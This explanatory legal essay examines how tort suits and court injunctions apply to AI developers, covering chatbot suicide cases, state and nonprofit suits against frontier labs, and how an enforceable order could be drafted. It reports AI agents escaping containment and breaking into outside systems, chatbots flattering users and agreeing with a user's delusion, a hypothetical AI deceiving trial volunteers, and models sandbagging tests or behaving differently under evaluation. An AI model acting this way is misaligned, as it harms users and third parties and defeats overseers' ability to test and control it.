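A judge who can't forbid a company from taking a 5% risk of harm can still make it pay if the harm occurs, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. The chatbot companies Character Technologies and OpenAI added protections for teenagers after bereaved parents sued them, although regulators and journalists were also pressing them. Liability is a much weaker deterrent for the largest risks, because no company can pay for a catastrophe. A developer worth $50 billion has the same amount to lose whether its model does $50 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

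### What an injured person has to prove

Under negligence law, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Juries apply the same idea but rarely do the calculation.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. American law mostly reserves this for activities classed as abnormally dangerous. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and he thinks building the most advanced AI belongs in the same category.

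Product liability covers companies that sell or distribute a defective product. The defect can be a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design or a missing warning. A chatbot that encourages suicide probably has a design defect, since every copy has the same flaw. Some courts ask whether a design is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the company was negligent.

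US courts have not settled whether software is a product. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how the law should treat foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A plaintiff who claims negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury.

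Companies generally have a duty to avoid causing foreseeable physical injury, but courts sometimes excuse them when a criminal misuses their products. A woman suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The duty is also much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. If a developer carelessly builds a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may recover nothing under existing negligence law.

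A court can find breach by judging the conduct of the people who released a model, even though the model is a vast array of numbers and its own developer often cannot explain a particular answer. Ramakrishnan points out that in car cases courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the accident rate. In one suit against OpenAI, the plaintiffs allege that the company brought forward the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Emails and testimony can confirm or refute these allegations.

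Causation is harder to prove. If a developer skipped a test and its model then hurt someone, the plaintiff must show that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have seen the problem and fixed it. Weil argues that many plaintiffs will fail at this point because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the rule when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

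This reply is convincing for chatbots, whose makers keep records of the conversations. It is less convincing for a cyberattack by someone who downloaded a model and ran it privately, since the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this difficulty in tracing harm gives developers a reason to prefer open release, even though it can be the riskier choice.

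### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because it covers everything a developer does. It can apply when a model causes harm during testing, as when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test in July 2026 and hacked another company's database. It can also apply when thieves steal a model from a badly protected server. Product liability would not cover either case, because it usually requires a sale or distribution.

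He also worries that strict liability would keep useful models off the market. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers, but it may help defenders more. Its developer earns only part of that benefit, but under strict liability it would pay for all the harm from misuse. A court applying negligence can weigh the benefits to everyone.

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways. Courts would recognize a duty not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, which would help the defrauded customer. They would also adopt a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which, if a chatbot urged a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. The family would not need an expert to testify against the industry. Willing experts could be hard to find because many independent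 experts used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models.

Weil objects that a developer is negligent only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. If nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's behavior, no such precaution existed, and the developer isn't liable for choosing to release the model. Ramakrishnan answers that the release can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company can be liable for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behavior unpreventable. Developers claimed instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. But those cases mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users, a danger that developers knew about. A developer sued over a new kind of accident would have more reason to argue that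 nobody knew how to predict or prevent it.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities will become harder to apply to AI developers as more companies build powerful models, because many courts will not put a common activity in that category.

### When the damage exceeds what the company can pay

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. If the developer can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected liability is 1% of that, or $500 million. The victims would bear the other $9.5 billion of expected loss without compensation.

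Halving the risk would be worth $5 billion to society but would reduce the developer's expected bill by only $250 million, so a company that cared only about money would spend no more than that to do it.

| Rule | Most the developer would spend to halve the risk |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, if it could pay for all the damage | $5 billion |
| Strict liability, with $50 billion to lose | $250 million |
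| Negligence, with $50 billion to lose | $500 million |
| Strict liability, with $200 billion in assets and insurance | $1 billion |

Negligence works better than strict liability here because a developer that takes the precaution owes no damages if the court agrees that it was careful enough. Ramakrishnan makes this point with a similar example and adds that negligence gives a company's lawyers an argument to make to its executives. But by the same arithmetic, a $1 billion precaution would still not be worth it to the developer under negligence, even though it would save society $5 billion.

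*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for accidents small enough that the developer can pay. Weil, who also discusses the proposal in Daniel Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), gives the example of an AI system that cannot recruit enough people for a drug trial honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. The participants' injuries might cost a few million dollars. But the incident would also show that the developer had released a system it could not control, and the same failure in a stronger system might have been disastrous. Punitive damages would make the developer pay for having taken that larger risk.

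In the $1 trillion example, these payments would have to make up the missing $9.5 billion. If the developer could expect ten smaller accidents for each 1% chance of catastrophe, a court could add $950 million to each award. But if there was only a one-in-five chance of a single such accident, the extra award would have to be $47.5 billion, nearly everything the company had. The method depends on near misses being fairly common and someone estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

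Existing law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, a condition Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages to exceed nine times the compensation. If each accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's formula would require 95 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, so his proposal has some chance in court, but a legislature could adopt it much more easily than a judge could.

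A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online discussion of his proposal. He would set the highest damages for accidents when preventing them would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. An AI system deceiving trial volunteers would qualify, while an ordinary robot injury might not. The distinction makes sense, but courts would need to know which failures lead to catastrophe, and AI researchers disagree about that.

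Insurance would make more money available to victims, and an insurer might charge careful developers less. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version of Weil's plan in which developers would have to buy more insurance as their models became more dangerous. American nuclear plants already have to carry insurance and share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory insurance on the grounds that an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a developer, whereas a certifier that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

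That argument assumes that insurers can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt this in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, partly because of the record of cybersecurity insurance. An employee of a start-up that insures AI companies responds in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that the market is young and could still spread good practices, though he also asks whether its checks will become a formality. Established insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). No insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss, so part of a loss that large would remain uninsured.

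A company already facing ruin might even become less careful. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused a disaster and is awaiting trial. If it expects to lose everything, it might race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. He suggests that legislatures could make directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe and had not hired independent investigators. Directors would then have something of their own to lose, but they could not pay for the damage either.

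### The suits over chatbots

The lawsuits filed so far concern harms on a much smaller scale. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to Character Technologies' chatbots, killed himself. She claimed defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices.

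Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also allowed claims against Google for supplying essential computing technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026). That part of the ruling could matter a lot for AI safety because it suggests that a supplier with more money than the developer may have to pay part of the damages. But in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four related cases, before a jury had decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death or an appeals court had reviewed Conway's reasoning.

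In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing or warnings. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides could be right about the conversations, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still make a suicidal person worse. The jury would have to decide whether he would have lived if OpenAI had been more careful.

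In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined *Raine* with eleven other California suits in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431, 2026). OpenAI supported combining the suits, and Raine's father opposed it. In the petition for coordination, other plaintiffs blamed design choices such as a memory that stores intimate details, flattery that confirms whatever users feel, and constant availability. One of the twelve suits concerns a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT agreed with his delusion that she was plotting against him.

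Murphy paused the cases until the court system assigned a trial judge. Public reports through mid-October mention no ruling in the proceeding on whether OpenAI is liable. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims.

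On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits and share the same outside lawyers. They mainly claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when it had reason to know otherwise. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. No judge had tested these claims when Bernard and Hendrix wrote about them, days after the suits were filed. Also on October 14, lawyers for four more people filed suits in San Francisco that they expect to join the coordinated proceeding. Florida had sued in June and has asked for an injunction.

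The state suits are more relevant to frontier risks than the private ones. They cite AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, including the one that escaped in July, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A state that sues over deceptive statements also avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. New Mexico won its first penalty against Meta by counting violations, without proving what had happened to each child. But a developer can reduce this kind of liability by promising less, which would not make its models safer.

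### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words because users have a right to receive them. American courts had used the amendment to reject suits that blamed songs for suicides. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). She might have reconsidered after hearing more evidence, but the case settled first.

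Her ruling did not address Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's posts. A chatbot generates its own messages, so its developer looks more like an author than a host. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A developer could reply that its model draws on other people's writing and responds to users' prompts, and National Law Review predicts that this defense will come up in the ChatGPT cases.

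Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 protection than AI developers do, but it has not kept them out of court. In August 2026, just before Meta's trial in Oakland, a federal appeals court dismissed the company's Section 230 appeal and refused to delay the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

OpenAI's filings also call ChatGPT a service rather than a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a judge agrees, the plaintiffs suing the company could lose their product liability claims, but they could still try to prove negligence.

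### Did the companies change their products?

Both companies acted soon after the suits. Character Technologies announced new protections for minors as Garcia's case became public in October 2024. That December, days after two Texas families sued, it described a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations and promised parental controls, which it released a month later. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model at the center of the suits, from ChatGPT.

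The timing suggests that the suits sped up some of these changes. OpenAI said it published its statement earlier than planned because of recent tragedies. But Character Technologies could not have built its first new protections in a day, so it probably began work before Garcia filed. When it barred teenagers from open-ended chats, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots the month before, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors the previous day. OpenAI had briefly withdrawn GPT-4o when it launched a newer model, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, and restored it after users complained.

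The prison and school studies could compare places under court order with places that were not. Nobody has made a similar comparison for chatbot companies, and it would be difficult because a company that has not been sued can still see what happens to its rivals. The lawsuits also produced much of the publicity that regulators and legislators were responding to, so they may have had more effect indirectly than through the threat of damages. Ramakrishnan cites research in which fear of damage to their reputations deterred companies more than the money they might lose in court.

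He thinks developers may take some larger risks seriously partly because they could face tort suits. His example is that Anthropic delayed the public release of a model in April 2026 because it was unusually good at hacking. But the company gave the danger itself as its reason, and a cyberattack would have hurt its business even without a lawsuit.

### Selective, late and expensive

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that lawsuits are a poor guide to safe behavior. Many injured people never sue, because their losses are hard to prove or because they have signed away the right to go to court. The cases that go forward take years, by which time the technology has changed. According to its paper *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on the tort system goes to lawyers and overhead. Large companies can afford legal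 costs better than small ones, so the threat of lawsuits may protect them from competition. R Street would prefer testing standards that industry develops with government, public reporting of incidents, and quick ways to settle ordinary disputes.

The overhead figure looks too high. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns against excessive litigation, has estimated that just over half of the money reaches the people who sued. Verdicts are slow, but companies do not always wait for one before making changes. Character Technologies and OpenAI both announced changes almost immediately after being sued, and a court ruled on Character Technologies' legal defenses seven months after Garcia filed her suit.

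R Street's own plan also relies on courts. R Street accepts that developers should pay when a defective system causes a tangible injury, and it wants judges to enforce the standards that industry adopts. A developer would be easier to sue for negligence if it ignored a widely used test, and would have a better defense if it followed the test. These standards would make liability more predictable but would not replace it.

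The objection that lawsuits are selective is harder to answer. Lawsuits have mostly given developers reason to protect distressed users, especially teenagers, because those are the people who have been hurt and whose families have sued. Developers have learned little from them about how careful to be with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Liability also won't lead companies to fund enough research into that question. Weil, who wants liability to be the center of AI policy, concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that safety research benefits everyone, including the rivals of the company that funds it.

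Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for danger. A company that tests its model and finds a serious risk has created evidence that a plaintiff can use. If it releases the model anyway, it may owe punitive damages. Settlements can then prevent the public from learning what the plaintiffs found. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because developers have most of the expertise needed to discover the risks. In 2024 he argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate their models before release, with independent experts checking the work, because the dangerous capabilities he once thought were some way off have begun to appear.

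## Can a court order an AI developer to stop or to build differently?

Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless an outsider has approved its safety measures, although no statute requires such approval. Four nonprofits have asked a San Francisco court to stop five developers from building more advanced models. By mid-November 2026 no judge had ruled on either request. Courts rarely restrain a company before trial unless serious harm is likely, and the harm these plaintiffs fear most is enormous but uncertain. An order requiring developers to let outsiders test new models or to report dangerous incidents would be easier to justify than a ban and much easier to enforce.

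### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state initially sought civil penalties and changes such as limits on the data OpenAI collects from children under 13, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September.

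On September 28 Uthmeier asked for much more. He moved for a temporary injunction (Florida's term for a preliminary injunction) that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", the motion's words as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) lists several smaller requests. OpenAI would have to get parental consent before collecting young children's data and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate ChatGPT is. The motion also targets the chatbot's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the ban on development would bind Altman as well as the company.

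The request to halt development rests on a public nuisance claim. Uthmeier calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". Like the nonprofits in their own suit, he alleges that AI agents have repeatedly escaped their developers' control and tried to break into outside computer systems. OpenAI has acknowledged several of these incidents. But Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far have caused no known real-world harm.

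OpenAI has said publicly that it is willing to work with Florida on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also pointed out that it had paused training its most capable models, a step it announced three days before Uthmeier filed the motion. OpenAI wrote in November, in "Managing frontier AI risk", that the pause ran from September 20 to October 1. The judge had not ruled on the motion by November 13, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), and public reports give no hearing date.

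### Four nonprofits against five developers

*Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* began on November 12, 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the nonprofits.

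They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, because a company that breaks another law in the course of business has also committed an unlawful practice. The nonprofits cannot recover damages under it, but they can ask for an injunction. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

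- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits argue that this conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers health and interferes with people's use of their property, including computers. In California, a private party can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury. The nonprofits may be able to avoid that requirement by presenting the nuisance as an unfair business practice. They would still need standing, and they argue that they have it because AI risks forced them to divert resources from other work.

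Swenson reports that they want to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, while Claims Journal describes a ban on further development of the most advanced ones. An order of the second kind would leave the companies free to build small models.

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant as of November 13. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so no formal response was due before mid-December. The nonprofits could wait for a trial, which may take years, or ask for a preliminary injunction, as Florida has.

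### Would a judge act before trial?

To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. OpenAI relied on this test in 2025 to oppose an emergency order that a woman had requested in Virginia. Florida's courts use a similar test. California's courts mainly weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

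Florida's strongest claim is probably deception, since New Mexico has already persuaded a jury that Meta misled the public about safety. But an injunction has to be tailored to the wrong proven in court. If OpenAI described ChatGPT as safer than it was, a judge can order it to stop doing so, though that probably wouldn't justify a ban on building the next model, which only the nuisance claim could support.

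The worst precedent for Florida's nuisance claim comes from its own courts. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County asked a judge to make gun manufacturers redesign their products. A state appeals court refused, calling the suit an attempt to "regulate firearms and ammunition through the medium of the judiciary". It also held that the manufacturers did not control the criminals who misused the guns. Florida can answer the point about control, because the agents it complains about ran on OpenAI's own systems, but it has no easy answer to the objection that it is using the courts to regulate.

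In California, the nonprofits' chances depend on which of the five practices is at issue. Hacking is already a crime, so a judge could plausibly find it unlawful to deploy agents that hack, though the nonprofits would have to explain how a company breaks that law when it did not intend the break-in. No law forbids developing artificial general intelligence. California judges can also decline to hear an unfair competition claim that would require them to do a regulator's job, as an appeals court did in *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007) when it was asked to enforce minimum staffing levels in nursing homes. But a state department already inspected those homes, whereas no California agency approves AI models before companies build them. The nonprofits can fairly say that nobody else will do the job if the court declines.

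Irreparable harm is the hardest part of the test for anyone worried about a catastrophe. Extinction would be irreparable, but a plaintiff must also show that it is likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmentalists wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off California because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought courts should remain free, as they traditionally were, to act on a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff's legal case is very strong. Her approach would suit AI risk much better.

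Florida may be able to get around this problem. The state's appeals courts have held that a judge can presume irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce a law that protects the public. A judge might not halt a company's research based on a presumption designed for building codes, but the presumption gives Uthmeier an advantage over the nonprofits.

In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court later held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give the remaining plaintiff standing. The law professor Eric Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges could review such a danger without mastering the physics, by examining how far to trust the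 people who called the experiment safe, including whether those people had an interest in going ahead.

Plaintiffs did better against another new technology when they could show that an agency had not followed a required procedure. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the University of California from releasing genetically engineered bacteria onto a potato field. An appeals court upheld that part of his order the following year because the National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment without properly assessing its environmental risks, as a federal statute required. The judges only had to find that the agency's assessment was inadequate, not that an ecological disaster was likely. The experiment went ahead in 1987. An AI developer that skips a test required by law could face the same kind of order, but a private company has no general duty to assess the risks of a new model before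 training it.

### Weighing a small chance against a certain cost

Judge Richard Posner turned the balance of hardships into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). It resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer if the judge refuses the injunction, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it.

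Suppose, for illustration, that halting development for a year would cost OpenAI $20 billion, and that without the halt there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The expected harm from refusing to order the halt is then $100 billion.

| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Expected harm the order would prevent | Harm of refusing × P | Harm of granting × (1 − P) | Result |
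|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $18 billion | Refuse |
| 20% | $100 billion | $20 billion | $16 billion | Grant |
| 20%, but rivals carry on | $20 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion | Refuse |

The second row favors the plaintiff even though the disaster is very unlikely and the plaintiff will probably lose at trial. A court that follows *Winter* would never reach this calculation, because harm with a 0.1% chance of happening is not likely. The third row assumes that stopping OpenAI alone would remove only a fifth of the risk, since its rivals would keep building. This is the best argument for suing five developers together, as the nonprofits have done.

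The formula also has a weakness that favors plaintiffs. If the possible loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it can outweigh any burden on the defendant, so almost anyone with a frightening theory could stop almost anything. Judges therefore have good reason to want evidence of how likely the loss is.

In California, private plaintiffs must also usually post a bond before a preliminary injunction takes effect, to cover the defendant's losses if the court later decides it should not have granted the order. A judge could set a modest amount, but freezing five of the largest AI developers could cause many billions of dollars in losses, and four nonprofits could not guarantee anything close to that. A Florida judge, by contrast, can excuse the state from posting a bond.

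The developers would probably argue that a halt would harm the public interest by delaying medical and scientific work and helping China. The federal government could support them, since President Trump wants rapid AI development for reasons of national competition. Its support could matter because in *Winter* the Supreme Court gave great weight to admirals who said they needed the sonar training. The plaintiffs would answer that losing control of AI would be bad for every country. A judge unwilling to order a halt before trial could offer an early trial instead. A federal judge in California did this in March 2025 when she refused Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring while his suit was pending.

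### Using executives' own warnings against them

The operators in the collider case insisted there was no danger, but AI executives have been warning about their own industry for years, and both sets of plaintiffs rely heavily on those warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* also cites Musk, Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and a Google DeepMind paper. Florida cites Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September and sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed its request and "asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do so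 that he could not steer toward the Sirens.

A party's own statements are usually admissible against it, even when the same words from an outsider would be inadmissible hearsay. A company that has warned of a danger will find it difficult to call that danger science fiction or say nobody could have foreseen it. But Amodei's estimate is an admission only against Anthropic. Altman's 2015 blog post about superhuman machine intelligence is weaker evidence against OpenAI, because he wrote it months before the company existed.

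The larger difficulty is that the warnings are weak evidence for an order against one company. Amodei's 25% was an estimate about the whole future of AI, not the chance that Anthropic's next model will cause a disaster. It also falls short of "likely", and further short of the "highly probable" harm that New Mexico's courts require. An executive can believe that AI is dangerous and also that the world is safer if his own company stays ahead of less careful ones. He could then support an enforced slowdown across the industry and still oppose a court order that binds only his firm.

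Companies may, however, have reason to prefer an order that covers all of them. Bot Mutiny notes a separate suit, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Obeying the same injunction would let competitors slow down together without making an agreement that risks breaking antitrust law.

The complaint's most useful quotation is Anthropic's warning that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. The warning appeared in a document that the company filed with the US securities regulator two days before the suit, as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast. But they can also sue over omissions, so lawyers list every risk they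 can think of. The warning is good evidence of how large the harm could be, but it gives no probability.

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports attorneys' doubts that anyone can sue to stop an AI disaster before it happens. The attorneys are probably right about a general halt to development. Their doubts are less convincing for an order based on past events, such as break-ins by a company's agents. In that case the plaintiff can prove a past harm and ask the judge to prevent a repetition, which courts routinely do.

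### Writing an order that a judge could enforce

A judge who issues an injunction must specify what the defendant may not do. Florida's rules require the judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail without referring to another document, and federal courts will not hold a defendant in contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order covered the defendant's conduct. In February 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to stop using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). Anyone can open the app and check whether OpenAI is complying.

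If a judge ordered that "OpenAI shall not develop any model more capable than its current models without approved safety guardrails," the parties would dispute almost every term.

A judge could define "more capable" by the computing power used in training, which a company can estimate before it starts. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses this measure and applies above 10^26 operations. But if OpenAI's best existing model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a new one that took 1.5 × 10^26 and learned from better data could be more capable without violating the order. The judge could use test scores instead, but nobody knows a model's score until the company has trained it, so OpenAI might violate the order before it knew. OpenAI might also train a model to do badly on the chosen tests.

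The word "develop" is almost as troublesome because engineers continually retrain existing models, sometimes to fix the flaws that led to the lawsuit. A ban on development, read literally, would stop this retraining. An exception for safety fixes would give the company a reason to call every upgrade a safety fix.

"Approved" doesn't specify who must approve or by what standard. If the judge names an outside evaluator without setting a standard, the evaluator will decide what OpenAI may build. Judge Biedscheid refused New Mexico's request for a monitor over Meta partly for this reason. If the standard is OpenAI's own safety policy, the company can weaken the policy unless the order applies the version in force on a certain date. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October face a harder problem, because they want to bar self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are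 "aligned with human values", and no accepted test exists for that.

Even when the test is clear, approval doesn't prove that a model is safe. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 chances to break out of a contained environment and it never does. The evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But at that rate, there could still be up to about 3,000 escapes if customers gave the model a million similar tasks. A model might also behave better when it can tell that it's being tested.

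A judge could write something more modest:

1. At least 30 days before anyone outside OpenAI can use a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or before the company gives it live internet access, OpenAI shall give a named evaluator full access to it.
2. The evaluator shall run the tests set out in this order and file the results with the court.
3. If the model breaks out of its test environment, OpenAI shall not release it or connect it to the internet until the judge has held a hearing.
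4. OpenAI shall report any unauthorized access by its models to outside computers within 72 hours of discovering it.

Each breach of this order would be a specific event with a date, such as OpenAI releasing the model on day 29, withholding part of it from the evaluator or reporting a break-in on day five. The first item covers internet access as well as release because a rule about public release would not have applied to the July escape. The list of tests would go out of date, so the judge would have to let either side propose new ones. Both sides could nominate evaluators, and the judge could have OpenAI pay the one she chose.

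| Order | What would count as a breach | How a judge might learn of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more capable models | Training a model above a fixed limit | Computing records or an employee's tip | Rivals continue, and better methods get around the limit |
| Duty to submit to outside evaluation | Releasing or connecting a model before the evaluator has finished | The evaluator knows what it received and when | Tests can miss dangers, and few evaluators are independent |
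| Duty to report incidents | Missing the deadline after discovering an incident | Victims, employees or documents in a later suit | It comes after the event and rewards a company for not looking |

A reporting order fits existing law best. If Florida proves that OpenAI misled people about safety, an order to disclose its models' failures would directly correct the deception. It would also go further than California's incident-reporting law, which concentrates on incidents that injure people or show a greatly increased risk of catastrophe and so may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody.

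An order requiring evaluations would prevent more harm, but a judge would have to connect it to a proven wrong, such as agents that broke into other companies' systems because nobody had tested them properly. A ban on development would prevent the most harm if it covered every developer, but it has the weakest support in existing law.

### What two attorneys general got without a trial

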